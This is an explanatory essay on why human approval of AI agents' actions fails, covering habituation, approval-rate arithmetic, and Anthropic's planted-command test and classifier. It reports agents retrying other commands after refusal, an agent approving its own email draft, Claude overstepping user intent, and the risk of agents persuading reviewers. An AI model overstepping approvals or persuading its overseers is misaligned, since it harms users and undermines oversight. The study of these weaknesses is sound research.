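# How approving an AI agent's actions differs from heeding a security warning

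## Security warnings, approval requests and what "fatigue" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending email or filling in web forms, and other software carries them out. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show an approval request, a message asking a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. Approval requests look much like security warnings, a much older kind of message in which a browser or operating system warns users that something they are about to do may be dangerous.

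One of the firmest findings from decades of research on security warnings is that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Designers of AI agents commonly expect the same to happen with approval requests, and they call the expected loss of scrutiny "approval fatigue." Whether they are right depends on how similar approval requests are to security warnings and on what "fatigue" means, since the word covers several processes with different causes and remedies.

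### Two screens

One example of a security warning is a browser's certificate warning. A certificate is a file that a website uses to prove to the browser that it is the site at that address, so that the two can set up an encrypted connection. When a user follows a link, the browser checks the certificate. If it has expired, belongs to a different site, or comes from an issuer the browser does not trust, the browser holds back the page and fills the window with a warning.

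Users trigger a browser's certificate warning themselves, by trying to visit a site of their own choosing. The browser's developers wrote the text in advance, and everyone who meets the same error reads nearly the same words, apart from the site's name and an error code. The text warns that the connection is not private and that someone could be intercepting passwords or card numbers. It doesn't establish whether anyone is, and often the cause is only that an administrator forgot to renew the certificate. A prominent button leads back to the previous page. The option to continue is usually behind a smaller link, and for some sites the browser doesn't offer one. Users who turn back give up their task or find another way to do it, and the browser does nothing more.

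A programmer might ask a coding agent to find out why a project's tests fail. Several steps into the work, the agent's software stops and displays a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system: `rm -rf node_modules && npm install`. The command deletes the folder that holds the project's downloaded libraries, then downloads them again. It looks alarming to a newcomer but is routine for most JavaScript programmers.

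The model, not the programmer, chose this step, and a rule in the surrounding software (stop before any shell command) triggered the request. The product's designers wrote the question and the buttons, while the model wrote the command just now, perhaps with a short description such as "Reinstall dependencies." The request describes a specific action but no hazard, so the programmer has to work out whether there is one. The buttons typically offer to run the command, to run it and stop asking about commands like it, or to refuse.

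Refusing an agent's command blocks that command but does not stop the agent from pursuing the task. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to try other paths after a user denies a request. A programmer who clicks "no" may therefore face a different command with the same purpose a few seconds later. This does not happen with a certificate warning, because the browser is not itself trying to get the user to the page.

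### What an approval request contains

An approval request consists mainly of a tool and its arguments. A tool is any software the model can call, such as the shell, a file editor or a connector to an email account. The arguments are the details of one call, such as the command, file or recipient. The request often also includes a description in the model's own words. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that separates these parts. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. Anthropic gives the second model the user's messages and the executable part of each call, but removes the descriptions and other prose so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A human reviewer may well see that prose.

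Approval requests are now common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had runtime approval, in which the agent pauses and waits for a person's decision. Only configurable limits on what an agent can reach were more common, appearing in 16. The count is based on public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, so it shows which products include the feature but gives little indication of how often users encounter it.

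For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them (Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and OpenAI's coding agent Codex) asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time, with frequent prompts. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, works in a remote browser and gave the researchers no way to approve or deny what it did there. They also saw the Claude chatbot approve the creation of an email draft by itself when it was set to "Needs approval."

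Approval requests vary widely in how much information they give. According to Wang and colleagues, some products show little more than a question asking whether to allow the action. Claude Code shows the raw command by default and, for changes to files, a diff, which compares the old text with the new line by line. A few other products add an explanation of the risk. By far the most common form is a single command on a single line.

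Designers also decide which actions trigger a request, and therefore how many requests there will be. Claude Code asks by default before running commands or modifying files. Codex lets most actions run freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can touch, and asks only when an action would cross the boundary. Other products compare each action with a list of dangerous patterns. Wang and colleagues write, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that asking every time can produce dozens of requests for one task, such as reorganizing a program's login code.

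Approval requests usually offer some or all of four choices: allow once, allow for the rest of the session, allow always, or refuse. Some products offer only yes or no, but Wang and colleagues found that the most common arrangement was yes or no with an option to remember the answer. A few systems also let the user edit the action or add a comment. A remembered approval creates a standing permission, a rule that lets a class of actions run without further requests. In plan approval, as with the coding agent Devin, the user accepts an outline of the whole job before the agent starts, and so judges the plan before there are any commands to review.

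### Four mechanisms under one word

Here, "fatigue" means any loss of scrutiny as requests accumulate. Four mechanisms can cause that loss, and people who use the word rarely say which they mean.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus because the stimulus is repeated. Someone who moves to a flat beside a railway hears every train in the first week and hardly any by the second month, without making any judgment about the trains. In a related effect, generalization of habituation, the weakened response spreads to new messages that look similar. A person who has dismissed hundreds of cookie banners may dismiss an unfamiliar dialog box of the same shape before reading it.

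False-alarm learning happens when people learn from experience that harm rarely follows a message, and so give it less weight. For example, people who live on a street where the wind sets off car alarms every night stop going to the window. They may still hear the alarms, but they have concluded, reasonably given their evidence, that the alarms rarely mean trouble.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Shoppers who check every supermarket receipt but find an overcharge only once a year can look straight at one and miss it. Unlike people who ignore a car alarm, these shoppers still think checking is worthwhile and still do it, but they search less well because they almost never find anything.

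Overload means missing things because there is more to check than time or attention allows. A teacher marking ninety essays by morning will miss mistakes they would catch in a set of ten. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about how agents handle files, gives an example involving agents. User review contributed to 105 of the reports, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. According to the paper, some users turn on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Such reports don't show how many users do this, but the motive they record has more to do with workload than with a dulled response.

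Distinguishing the mechanisms matters because each implies a different effect when designers change the requests. Designers could send fewer requests with the same share of harmful ones, make the requests more varied, or make them more accurate, meaning that a larger share concern something harmful. The predictions below follow from the definitions.

| Mechanism | Fewer requests, same share harmful | More varied requests | More accurate requests, same number |
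|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Scrutiny improves | Scrutiny improves if people notice the variety | Little change |
| False-alarm learning | Little change | Little change | Scrutiny improves once people have experienced the difference |
| Low-prevalence effect | Little change | Little change | Scrutiny improves |
| Overload | Scrutiny improves | No gain; unfamiliar requests may take longer to read | Little change |

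The effect of reducing approval requests depends on which ones are removed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes 200 requests a day and 2 of them, or 1 percent, are for harmful actions. If its designers cut the number to 40 without regard to danger, repetition and workload fall, but the harmful share stays at 1 percent and a reviewer still learns that requests are almost always harmless. If a filter instead removes 160 harmless requests and keeps both harmful ones, the share rises to 5 percent and all four mechanisms should weaken.

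Suppose instead that the agent improves and proposes a harmful action only once in ten days, while still making 200 requests a day. Harmful actions fall to 0.05 percent of requests. Far fewer of them reach the reviewer, but false-alarm learning and the low-prevalence effect both predict that the reviewer will be more likely to miss each one.

Researchers cannot distinguish these mechanisms using clicks alone. They commonly judge a security warning by its click-through rate, the share of warnings that users override, which in the field has varied widely between browsers and kinds of warning. The equivalent for agents is the approval rate, the share of approval requests that users accept, which Anthropic puts at 93 percent for Claude Code's manual prompts. Neither rate measures what the user noticed. The relevant measure for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that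 the user refuses. Harmful proposals are rare in ordinary use, so measuring the catch rate generally requires a planted-action test, in which researchers insert a known harmful action among ordinary requests and record whether the user refuses it.

### What warning research established about habituation

Of the four mechanisms, warning researchers have documented habituation most directly. Brain imaging and eye tracking over a five-day working week have shown that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see them repeatedly. Attention recovers at least partly overnight, when no warnings appear, but still declines over the week. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded permission warnings substantially less by the end than at the start. Warnings that changed their appearance remained more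 effective, though that result has complications. This is solid evidence that people respond less to a message when it is repeated with much the same look and wording. But the messages studied were about the user's own next step, and the evidence doesn't show how quickly responses weaken when the content of each message is new.

### How the findings reached agents

In January 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute NIST, issued *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked for evidence on how to secure agents. Anthropic and Perplexity, a company that runs agents for consumers and businesses, both replied in March and named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. They said that users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve actions without scrutiny,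 so the prompts stop working as a check. Microsoft argued in its reply that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

These statements come from companies with wide experience of real users, but the same companies sell a product that is worth more when it interrupts less. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges the connection, telling NIST that much of the efficiency benefit disappears if a person has to approve every action. Its account of auto mode also uses approval fatigue and the 93 percent figure to lead into a feature that removes most of the requests. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false. But the companies blame habituation, and the remedy they favor, making fewer requests and focusing them on riskier actions, would help with all four mechanisms, so its success would not confirm that habituation is the cause.

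Academic writers have also applied the idea of fatigue to agent approvals, with more explicit reference to the older research. Wang and colleagues say the stream of prompts in a coding session mirrors warning fatigue in browsers, though they note that they have not yet run user studies. Michael and Roesner see a high risk of "privacy fatigue," a weariness with privacy decisions that makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much. They too infer this from earlier work on other software. *Let the Agent Do It* is more cautious about why people approve a run of requests, allowing that the cause may be habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving under delivery pressure.

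*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of Perplexity's reply, points out that browser security assumes users can assess the risks of interactions between websites and act accordingly, but that agents now perform a growing share of those interactions. This complicates the analogy, because the old warnings addressed people who were about to click, whereas someone reading an approval request is judging a click that software proposes to make.

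Approval requests differ from security warnings in several ways, any of which might make fatigue better or worse. A certificate warning implies that the user should turn back, whereas most of what a coding agent proposes is work the user asked for, so approving it is usually correct. Each approval request names a particular action, while a warning names a general hazard. That detail may hold the user's attention or may only give them more to skim. Requests also arrive in the middle of work the user has handed over, perhaps while they are attending to something else. Part of a request's text comes from the system that proposed the action and cannot carry it out without approval, whereas the developers who wrote the certificate warning gain nothing when a user clicks through.

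## What an approval rate can and cannot show

A browser shows a certificate warning because a check has failed, but an agent's software usually requests approval because the proposed action is of a certain type, such as a shell command or a file change, and most actions of that type are harmless. Going ahead is therefore often a mistake after a warning but usually correct after a request, so a high approval rate is weaker evidence of poor decisions than a high click-through rate.

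### Browser warnings in the field

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013, using data that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users. Some of the warnings were for malware (malicious software) or phishing (sites that trick visitors into giving up passwords and other details), which both browsers identified using a list maintained by Google. The list contained so few mistakes that Akhawe and Felt put the ideal click-through rate for these warnings near 0 percent. Almost everyone who continued was heading for a dangerous site, so the click-through rate was close to the rate at which the warnings failed.

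Certificate warnings are harder to judge, because the browser usually can't distinguish an attack from an administrator's mistake. Akhawe and Felt describe two views of how users should respond. One is that the warning should deter everyone, even when there is no attack, so that site owners have a reason to fix their certificates. The other is that it should help users recognize false alarms, so the ideal clickthrough rate is 0 percent for real attacks and 100 percent for false alarms. Their own goal is 0 percent for all certificate warnings, and they expect browser makers to reach it partly by showing fewer false ones.

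| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of these six warnings. The exception, Chrome's certificate warning, shows how much a rate can depend on what the browser counts. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site with a faulty certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal. People may be especially careful on those sites, but their decisions there could not lower Chrome's rate.

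These figures are dated, since browser makers have redesigned their warnings since 2013. They still matter because comparisons with agents often assume much higher click-through rates. For example, Wang and colleagues write that users "click through 90%+ of SSL warnings without reading them." SSL warnings are certificate warnings. Their source for the figure is a 2022 study of analysts who monitor alarms for security teams, not of browser users.

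Older laboratory studies did find rates that high. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2009 experiment in which 90 percent of participants clicked through the certificate warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 to reach their bank's website. With the newer warning in Firefox 3, 55 percent did. When another team repeated the experiment, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the 2013 field data, the certificate error that Chrome users clicked through most often, an unrecognized issuer, had a click-through rate of 81.8 percent. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, another field study of Chrome, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that users click through about a fifth of malware warnings.

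At least a minority of people who click through browser security warnings are making a choice rather than dismissing them unread. The main text of Chrome's certificate warnings named the error, and users clicked through 57.4 percent of those about expired certificates, 24 points fewer than for unrecognized issuers. When Firefox users opened the dialog for trusting a faulty site, they unticked the box that would make the exception permanent 21.3 percent of the time. Many others acted quickly. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47 percent of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds.

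In the field, most people heeded most kinds of security warning. Where browser users did click through about nine warnings in ten, the warnings were of a kind that is often false. This evidence doesn't support treating an approval rate above 90 percent for agents as the same failure to heed warnings.

### The arithmetic of a high approval rate

Three quantities determine an approval rate. Let *b* be the share of requests that propose something harmful, *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, and *h* the catch rate. Then:

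approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *h*)

The first term is the harmless actions the reviewer approves, and the second is the harmful ones.

Suppose that 0.5 percent of requests are harmful (*b* = 0.005) and that reviewers refuse 2.5 percent of the harmless ones (*f* = 0.025), perhaps because a command is clumsy or they would rather do the step themselves. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are harmful and 9,950 are harmless, and a reviewer approves about 9,701 of the harmless ones. A perfect reviewer (*h* = 1) refuses all 50 harmful requests and has an approval rate of 97.0 percent. A poor reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of harmful requests approves about 43 of the 50 and has an approval rate of 97.4 percent.

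| Harmful share of requests | Catch rate | Approval rate | Harmful actions approved per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 13.6% | 97.4% | 43 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 100% | 92.6% | 0 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 96.9% | 432 |

Rearranging the formula makes the reason plain:

approval rate = 1 − *f* − *b*(*h* − *f*)

Going from a reviewer who catches no harmful commands to one who catches all of them lowers the approval rate by exactly *b*, the share of commands that are harmful, which is half a percentage point in the example. Refusals of harmless commands affect the approval rate much more because nearly all commands are harmless. A reviewer who refuses 5 percent of harmless commands instead of 2.5 percent lowers the approval rate by about two and a half points and prevents no additional harm.

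The approval rate also depends on the share of proposed actions that are harmful, so a change in that share can hide a change in the reviewer's vigilance. A poor reviewer whose agent proposes harmful actions 5 percent of the time has an approval rate of 96.9 percent, almost the same as the perfect reviewer's 97.0 percent with the safer agent. However, the poor reviewer approves 432 harmful actions, while the perfect reviewer approves none.

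An approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be, because reviewers can't refuse more harmful requests than they refuse in total. The catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) / *b*, where *b* is the share of requests that are harmful. If users approve 97 percent of requests and 10 percent are harmful, they catch at most 30 percent of the harmful ones. If only 0.5 percent are harmful, the limit is far above 100 percent and rules nothing out. The approval rate would be informative in an experiment that made half its requests harmful. It would be about 49 percent for the perfect reviewer and 92 percent for the poor one, a contrast that ordinary work doesn't offer.

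Microsoft faced the same difficulty with Windows Vista, which asked for consent whenever a program needed administrative privileges, which allow changes to the system itself. Like an agent's approval requests, these prompts appeared in response to a type of action, not a detected danger. Ben Fathi reported in *User Account Control*, an article on Microsoft's blog about building Windows 7, that home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of the prompts, and 91 percent after Vista's first service pack. He was concerned that they were answering out of habit.

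The Windows prompts often concerned something the user had just asked for, such as installing a program, and Windows' own components produced about 40 percent of them. Careful users would have approved nearly all of those too. Fathi had better evidence from a laboratory study, in which only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. But that study measured understanding. To say whether the prompts protected people, Microsoft would have needed to know how often they refused a malicious program.

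### Anthropic's figures for commands and plans

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, it reported that users who were still approving actions by hand approved 97 percent of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The company said that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex.

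A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. The perfect reviewer in the example approves 97 percent of requests, and a very good reviewer could easily approve more. Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode reported that its reviewing model, a classifier, blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions. It missed 17 percent of a separate set of 52 actions in which Claude had actually overstepped what the user wanted. If 0.5 percent of requests were harmful, a reviewer with those error rates would approve 99.2 percent of all requests.

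The earlier post put the human approval rate at 93 percent, so the published figure has risen by four points. Declining vigilance alone could explain this rise only if at least 4 percent of requests were harmful and users had gone from catching nearly all of them to catching nearly none. More likely, something else changed, such as the quality of the commands Claude proposes, the mix of users, or the method of counting. Many Claude Code users have also created standing permissions, which remove requests they would have approved anyway. This should lower the approval rate for the remaining requests, much as Firefox's memory for exceptions lowered its click-through rate.

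People's accounts of their own behavior give a more mixed picture than the 97 percent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one kind, but the share for any single kind ranged from 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected services. For each kind, most developers did not report often approving without close review, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly every approval is a reflex. But survey answers are weak evidence about attention, since people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

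Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. The company takes this to mean that users scrutinize and push back on plans more often.

The gap is large, and it counts against the idea that users approve whatever the software proposes. Someone who rejects four plans in ten has presumably read at least some of them. But people reject plans and refuse commands for different reasons. A harmless plan can still be the wrong approach, too elaborate, or based on a misreading of what the user wanted, and rejecting it may be a way to ask for a better one. In the formula, *f* is much higher for plans than for commands, so the approval rate would be lower for plans even if reviewers were equally alert to danger in both.

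Developers' answers to Wu and colleagues fit this reading. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65 percent said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54 percent said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51 percent said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 percent gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. These answers concern interventions in general, not plan approval in particular, and risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings. Still, the answers suggest that developers mostly interrupt agents to steer them.

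A single permission prompt is a poor place to correct the direction of an agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It* recommends that tools let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, but a yes-or-no question about a command covers only the action. A developer who dislikes the approach might well approve a harmless command and then type a correction. The 39 percent is therefore good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in one. Testing that would require putting harmful steps into plans and counting how many people object.

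### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic did run a planted-action test for individual commands, and the result is much stronger evidence against manual approval than the 97 percent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, which they did in an environment built for the purpose, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could do no damage.

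The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

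With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error on the 13.6 percent is about two points either way. It is less clear how well the testers represent people doing their own work, since nothing they cared about was at risk. A developer whose own files or customers' data could be harmed might read more carefully, and the older warning research gives some reason to expect this. Two laboratory studies found click-through rates of 55 to 80 percent for Firefox certificate warnings, while Akhawe and Felt later measured 33 percent in the field for a similar warning. They attributed part of the difference to the laboratory setting and said changes in wording may also have contributed.

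In the browser studies, 20 to 45 percent of people turned back in the laboratory and 67 percent in the field, which is one and a half to three and a half times as many. If Anthropic's test understated people's care by the same proportion, the real catch rate would be between 20 and 46 percent. Browser warnings and agent approvals are too different for this to be an estimate, but it gives a sense of scale. Even if the error were as large as the biggest one in those studies, users would still miss more than half of clearly dangerous commands.

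A little evidence from real use agrees with the direction of the experiment's result. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users miss something.

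The test was probably easier than real life in another way, because the planted command was "clearly dangerous" and many harmful commands are not. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on automated approval for coding agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile. In two projects the agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, which runs whatever instructions the project's own build file contains. The command is harmless in one project and harmful in the other, and no one could tell which from the text of the request. In tests on pairs like this, automated approvers that relied on the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe counterparts.

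That difficulty affects the classifier's result too, and the 89 percent is not a reliable estimate of its catch rate for harmful actions in general. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed substantially more than Anthropic had reported.

It is also unclear who the testers were. The article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them developers, according to Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who rarely uses a command line could read a destructive command carefully and still not realize that it is destructive. Anthropic doesn't report how experienced the testers were with coding agents or which commands it planted.

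Anthropic's commercial interest in fewer interruptions also matters, since it published the experiment as a reason to move most of its subscribers to auto mode. The vendor, not Anthropic, recorded the approvals, and the counts are specific enough to check against a replication. But Anthropic has described the study in two paragraphs of a product announcement, and a result this important to its case should be repeated independently. Willison, a software developer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to approve actions every few steps will not produce safe behavior. He calls for independent confirmation only of a different claim in the same article, about attacks through hidden instructions.

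Anthropic's earlier post conceded that the classifier was arguably a regression for someone who was "manually approving every action carefully." Its August article still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The 13.6 percent figure comes from a large group of paid testers who had no reminder to be careful, so it doesn't show what a motivated reviewer can achieve.

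The decline from 17 to 5 percent is the result that most resembles fatigue. Whether it shows individual people becoming less careful depends on how the study placed the dangerous command. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session." If Anthropic chose the position at random, the testers who met the command early and those who met it late would be similar groups, and something about being further into a session would have caused the drop. If the command came after a fixed amount of time, for instance, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would mostly be those who clicked quickly. The catch rate could then fall without anyone's attention changing, because careful readers would be over-represented in the early group and hasty ones in the late group.

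The classifier's flat rate suggests that the commands planted late were not inherently harder to recognize, but it can't rule out differences between the people as an explanation. The article doesn't give the number of testers in each group, which makes it difficult to judge how precise the 5 percent is.

If the decline is entirely real, and every tester would have done as well as the early group without fatigue, the testers would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. Fatigue during the session would then account for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 percent. Even after 50 prompts, when 95 percent of testers approved the command, the miss rate was only 12 points higher than the early rate of about 83 percent. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might recover some of those 12 points, but they would not lower the early rate.

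Several things could explain so many early misses. Years of similar dialogs may have habituated the testers before the experiment began. They may have read the command without understanding it, or understood it but assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter or that the software would not propose something dangerous. A question afterward could have helped to tell these explanations apart. In a 2006 laboratory study of certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt describe, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through without reading, and only one participant could later describe the warning's contents. Anthropic does not report asking its testers such a question, so it is impossible to know how many of the 910 people who approved the command had read it.

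## Whether varied content keeps attention from fading

People habituate to a particular stimulus, and their response recovers when the stimulus changes. Approval requests differ from one another much more than certificate warnings do, which is a reason to expect reviewers' attention to them to fade more slowly.

The argument's claims about habituation are well supported. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual account. The brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first encounters it, then automatically compares later stimuli with that model. People pay less attention to stimuli that match the model and more to those that don't. Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, including single-celled protozoa, so it is not a sign of carelessness.

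Approval requests also mostly differ from one another. A coding agent may run the same test command twenty times in an afternoon, but users can avoid many of the repeated requests by granting standing permissions. The remaining requests are then more varied than the agent's work as a whole.

The argument that varied content keeps attention from fading assumes that a new command inside a familiar dialog counts as a new stimulus. This assumption is its weak point, because researchers have tested changes in a warning's appearance much more thoroughly than changes in its text.

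### Warnings that change their appearance

Information systems researchers including Anthony Vance and Bonnie Anderson have spent years testing polymorphic warnings, which keep their message but change their look each time they appear. The group tested twelve variations on people in a brain scanner and chose the four that held attention best. One added a symbol, one turned the background red, one made the warning jiggle, and one enlarged it as it appeared.

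In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested these four variations over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day and rated the severity of warnings, while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, 20 that always looked the same and 20 that changed. Within a session, participants made about 0.31 fewer fixations each time an unchanging warning reappeared and about 0.20 fewer for a changing one, so variation slowed the loss of attention by about a third. Over all the week's showings, it slowed the loss by about a fifth.

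Eye movements don't show what people would do about a warning, so the group also ran a field experiment with 102 students over 15 weekdays. The researchers built an app store and asked the students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students to reject any app that wanted one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and quizzed them to check that they knew the four. Students saw about five warnings a day, more than a third of which included a risky permission. The experiment was in effect a planted-action test, and the share of risky apps that students rejected was its catch rate.

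Students began by rejecting 87 percent of the risky apps, whether their warnings changed in appearance or always looked the same. After three weeks, those with changing warnings still rejected 76 percent, while those with fixed warnings rejected 55 percent. In the study's statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 1.2 percent if the look changed and about 2.7 percent if it was fixed.

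The advantage lasted all three weeks of the experiment, but the researchers kept changing the warnings to preserve it. They designed 16 versions and gave each student a new set of four every four days. All the students in this group later said they had noticed the changes, so the advantage didn't depend on surprise alone. The experiment was too short to show whether people would eventually get used to the variation itself.

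### A fixed frame around changing text

The students whose warnings kept the same look are the closer match to people who review an agent's actions, because they too saw new text in a familiar format. Each warning listed permissions for a different app, which the researchers drew at random from a pool of 17. The students' catch rate fell by 32 points after about 70 warnings. Someone who uses a coding agent heavily could see that many requests in a day or two.

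Varied text did not prevent the decline, though it may have slowed it. Vance and colleagues could not measure the effect of varying the text because they had no group that saw identical text throughout. The students' text also varied less than an agent's commands do. The same 17 lines kept recurring, and students only had to recognize four of them, so the text was easy to skim. Programmers may have more reason to read a command because it gives them information about their own project.

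In other respects the students had an easier job. They had clear instructions about what to refuse and a threat of losing course credit if they approved too many risky apps, and they found a risky permission every few warnings. People who review an agent's actions usually have no list of forbidden commands, and harmful commands are much rarer.

Habituation may not explain all of the decline. None of the risky apps did any harm, so students might have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the apps were harmless for both groups, which is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap between the groups to habituation. But the group with changing warnings still lost 11 points, which could have come from false-alarm learning, boredom with the task or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent.

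Other research suggests that people can miss a change of text. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and others showed people a dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, the share who noticed fell by two-thirds when the dialog was shown more often. People reviewing an agent's actions have an advantage over these participants because they know the next request will probably be different.

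Habituation can also begin before a reviewer sees any approval requests, if it generalizes from other dialogs. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested for this generalization in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into animated and photographic ones. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" to dismiss a small notification showing their score. The researchers had styled the notification after Firefox's request for the user's location.

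At one point a security warning appeared in place of the notification. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after 14 notifications. Each person saw only one of several warnings, which resembled the notification to different degrees. The click-through rates below are calculated from the odds in the researchers' model.

| Security warning | Resemblance to the notification | Click-through rate with no earlier notifications | Click-through rate after 14 notifications |
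|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet that contains macros (small programs) | Slight | 13% | 8% |

People who had dismissed 14 harmless notifications were much more likely to share their location when shown a warning they had not seen before in the experiment. They also answered it about a second faster. To check whether tiredness was the cause, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as after none, which suggests that it was not.

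The evidence that the effect depends on visual resemblance is weaker. The four warnings differed in both meaning and looks, and Vance and colleagues note that a request to save a program in the middle of sorting pictures would seem odd to many people. Only about 2 people in 60 clicked through that warning in either group, too few to rule out a substantial rise. The increase for browser extensions was only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test. Vance and colleagues add that some participants may have become faster because they had learned where to click.

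The same group (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) published a longer article under the same main title, with two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment. They conclude that habituation can spread from notifications to security warnings even when people can consciously tell the two apart. They found that designers can reduce the spread by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of response.

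Generalization is a bigger problem for approval requests than for browser warnings. In the Batman experiment, the warning only resembled the notification, whereas an agent's request to list the files in a folder and its request to delete them usually appear in the same dialog, with the same buttons in the same places. When a harmful request appears, almost everything on the screen encourages the response a reviewer has learned from hundreds of harmless ones.

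A polymorphic warning repeats the same message with a different appearance, such as a red background or a jiggle, which can attract the eye of someone who has stopped reading. Approval requests look alike even when the commands differ, so a new command can interest only someone who has started to read it. The success of polymorphic warnings therefore doesn't show that varied commands would have the same effect.

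How different two commands look is also a poor guide to how much the difference matters. The commands `rm -rf ./tmp` and `rm -rf /tmp` differ by one character, but the first deletes a folder inside the project and the second deletes a folder that many of the computer's programs share. The commands `ls -la` and `git status` look nothing alike, yet both only display information. A reviewer who glances at each request will see that the last two commands are different but may well miss the difference between the first two. Even a reviewer who reads the whole command might not understand it.

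### Reminders about particular patients

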